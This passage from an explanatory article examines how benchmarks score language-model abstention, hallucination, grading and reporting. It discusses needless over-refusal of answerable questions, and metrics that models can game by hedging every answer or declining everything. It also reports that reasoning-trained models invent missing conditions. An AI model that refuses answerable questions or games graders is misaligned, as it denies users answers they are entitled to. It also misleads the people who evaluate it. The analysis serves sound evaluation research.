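At this level of accuracy, the hallucination rate can also rise without the model making any new mistakes. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions, roughly Fable 5.2's result, has a hallucination rate of 12/21, or 57%. If it learns the answer to one of the questions it had declined, the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%.

This affects Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The new right answer adds 0.10 points for accuracy but subtracts 0.14 for hallucination, so the index falls by about 0.04 points when it should rise. The same change raises the net score by a full point.

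### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

AbstentionBench covers reasons to abstain that a test of obscure facts leaves out. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets containing questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details, subjective answers or outdated information. They made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by removing necessary information. A model that has learned to solve problems like the originals may make an assumption about what is missing and continue.

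In a test of 20 leading models from early 2025, larger models abstained little better than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention but didn't solve the problem.

The decline is plausible, because reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers never rewards abstention. Liang, Zhai and Kang, whose own test appears below, cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues with a similar result, in which models trained by reinforcement learning invented missing conditions to complete an answer. The cause may therefore be the reward rather than long reasoning itself. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* supports this view, since it reports that a different reward improved abstention.

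Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evaluations to support the view that neither scale nor extended reasoning reliably fixes abstention, but their own measurements qualify the claim about scale. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that lacked the answer, and questions that required several documents, one of which was missing. Each set also contained answerable questions.

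The margin for each question is the model's raw score for its most likely answering token minus the score for its most likely abstaining token, such as the start of "I don't know". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to 41% for a Gemma model with 4 billion.

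The margin was higher for a randomly chosen answerable question than for a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81% of the time. Larger models in the same family generally separated the two kinds better, at least up to 14 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network on the models' internal activity to decide whether to answer or abstain. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the margin, and it abstained on answerable questions less than half as often. The models thus contained information about which questions were unanswerable that their replies didn't fully use.

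Newer commercial models also differ widely in how often they abstain. In Lei and colleagues' *UtilityBench*, Gemini 3.6 Flash declined nearly all the questions that called for a refusal, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined far fewer. This shows that a model can be good at solving problems and still abstain often. It is consistent with the finding about reasoning training, which compared models with and without that training. The 24% figure reflects the training methods of early 2025 and may not describe current ones.

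### Explaining what is missing

A bare "I don't know" is a poor reply to the dog owner who forgot to mention the dog's weight, because it doesn't say what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) introduces a test that also checks whether the model identifies the missing information. One problem states that cos(arctan(x)) = x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A model may invent a value for y, decline but ask about something irrelevant, or decline and point out that y is undefined. A test that counts only refusals would give the last two replies the same credit.

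Abstain-Test has about 2,900 questions, drawn from suitable parts of AbstentionBench and from a set of mathematics problems with missing conditions. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference explanation of what each unanswerable question lacks. A judge model compares the tested model's explanation with the reference.

The test has six measures, three for each kind of question:

| | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
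|---|---|---|
| Main result | Share answered correctly | Share refused |
| Other outcome | Share met with "I don't know" | Share refused with a correct explanation |
| Rate within a subset | Accuracy on those answered | Correct explanations among those refused |

A model that answered every question with only "I don't know" would score 100% for refusals but zero for explanations. The explanation score is therefore harder to inflate by declining everything, but a judge may reject a valid explanation because it differs from the reference. For example, if a question lacks two necessary details and the reference names only one, the judge may reject an explanation that names the other.

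Liang and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Abstain-R1, with rewards that match these measures. On an unanswerable question, the model received 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for a correct explanation. They report that it handled unanswerable questions substantially better than the untrained model and was competitive with much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1.

Abstain-R1 learned to notice when a question was missing information, but its reward discouraged it from abstaining when a question was answerable and it didn't know the answer. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1, so guessing always earned more than abstaining.

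### Finding the needless refusals

Abstain-Test and *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* both report the share of answerable questions that a model declines. This share is only an upper limit on needless refusals, because the model might have answered some of those questions wrongly. Finding the actual number requires a second run in which the model is forced to answer, like the one Pan and colleagues used.

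The forced answers also show how high the error penalty must be for the refusals to pay. If a share f of the forced answers is right, abstaining gave up f right answers and avoided 1 − f wrong ones per declined question. It paid on average if

λ > f/(1 − f).

For GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, where f was about a tenth, abstaining was worthwhile at any penalty above about 0.11.

Even when a model's refusals look justified on average, some may be avoidable. Suppose a model declines 240 questions and gets 36 of them (15%) right when forced to answer. These could consist of 200 questions on which it had a 5% chance of being right and 40 on which it had a 65% chance. At λ = 1, it should have declined only the 200. Sampling several forced answers to each question would help separate the two groups.

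An outside researcher could run this check on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis published from the first version of the benchmark. If a model declined 240 of them and answered 15% of those correctly when forced, the standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish mostly justified refusals from mostly needless ones. Newer models may have been trained on the published questions, which could inflate their forced accuracy.

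### Faults in grading

Graders must decide how to score hedged replies. The instructions for AA-Omniscience's grader include an example question about who first proposed a certain thought experiment. The correct answer is Carl Ginet. The sample reply disclaims knowledge but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, and the instructions count it as not attempted. A model that attached such a disclaimer to every answer could therefore never lose a point, even though users would still read its guesses. But the test prompt asks for just the answer, without explanation, which probably makes hedging rarer than in ordinary conversation.

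The same instructions are inconsistent about precision. "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" counts as only partly correct when the reference is 28. The instructions define a partly correct answer as accurate but at the wrong level of detail, yet "1.5" counts as incorrect when the reference is version 1.5.0 of a program. Regrading a reply from incorrect to partly correct changes the net score by the same amount as replacing the incorrect reply with an abstention.

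Such faults matter more as models improve. Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. If the grader wrongly rejected 3% of its right answers, that would account for about 2.4 of the 12 percentage points. For a Gemini 4 model with perhaps 2% wrong answers, the same fault could account for most of them. A change of grader can then look like a change in the model. Artificial Analysis switched its grader from a Gemini model in the first version to GPT-5.6 Luna in the second.

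Errors in recognizing abstentions also distort comparisons. AbstentionBench's judge mislabels 12% of replies. If it mislabels abstentions and answers at the same rate, a model that never abstains would appear to abstain 12% of the time, and a true difference of 10 percentage points between two models would shrink to 7.6.

Searching for fixed phrases takes fewer resources than using a judge, but it makes its own errors. A search for "don't know" would miss an abstention such as "You haven't told me the dog's weight". It would also count "Historians don't know when she was born, but she died in 1702" as a refusal, even if the question asked when she died. When Abstain-Test counts refusals of answerable questions, it requires "I don't know" in a set format. If a model not trained in that format declined in other words, the test could count its reply as an answer.

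Nguyen and colleagues detect abstention from only the first token of a reply, using a list of tokens they collected from typical refusals and checked by hand. This matched the decision in the full reply 97.6% of the time. The method is more reliable for models that begin with their decision than for models that reason at length before declining.

### Invitations to abstain

AA-Omniscience's system prompt invites the model to say it doesn't know and adds that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The results therefore show how models behave after a reminder that most users never give. GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate of 92% is more striking because the model almost always answered despite this invitation.

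The prompt doesn't state the penalty. Like OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, it is consistent with any λ above zero, but the net score sets λ to 1. A model that interpreted the instruction very cautiously would lose points even though its reading was reasonable. Since one line in a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains, a test should include runs with and without the invitation to abstain.

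The same issue arises when multiple-choice tests list "I don't know" among the options. Abstain-QA, an earlier test, includes this option, but Liang and colleagues removed it before using the test, so their results are not directly comparable with those from the original version.

### When declining everything scores well

At AA-Omniscience's launch, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth of 36. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a penalty of 0.5 might be better. But if a wrong answer counts as much as a right one, as it does at λ = 1, declining every question is better than giving more wrong answers than right ones. The other 33 models had either done that or only broken even. Lowering the penalty would raise their scores without making them more accurate. No model came close to declining everything, and even the most cautious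 attempted 42% of the questions.

The hallucination rate is easier to exploit, because a model that declines every question gets a perfect 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the original test was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters. It presumably knew very few of the answers and declined nearly all the other questions. Abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, has the same weakness. Luo and colleagues used it as their main measure and reported others in an appendix.

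### What a fair comparison must report

At a minimum, published results should include the number of questions a model answered correctly, partly correctly and wrongly, and the number it declined. Readers can then calculate coverage, selective risk and the score at any penalty they consider appropriate. Accuracy and the hallucination rate together give the numbers of right and wrong answers, but they combine partly correct answers with declined questions. For Claude Fable 5.1, the published attempt rate separates the two, showing that the model declined 6.6% of the questions and answered about 2.4% partly correctly. Published results should also give separate counts for answerable and unanswerable questions, and a claim about over-refusal requires the answers the model gives when forced to answer as well.

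The counts should all come from the same run. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes a disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." If a company takes the highest accuracy from one effort level and the lowest error rate from another, no user can get both together. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the model's system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

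A test result may come from more than one model. Anthropic's safety system can pass a flagged question from Claude Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions from tests that included AA-Omniscience. A report of a result should therefore state how many questions another model answered, along with the exact prompt, the effort level, the grader and the version of the test.

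Small differences in score can also be due to chance. With 6,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a net score a standard error of about 1 point, so the scores of 44 for GPT-6 Astra at its "high" setting and 43 for Claude Fable 5.1 don't establish which is better. Their counts are more informative, showing that Fable 5.1 answers more questions and GPT-6 Astra makes fewer errors.
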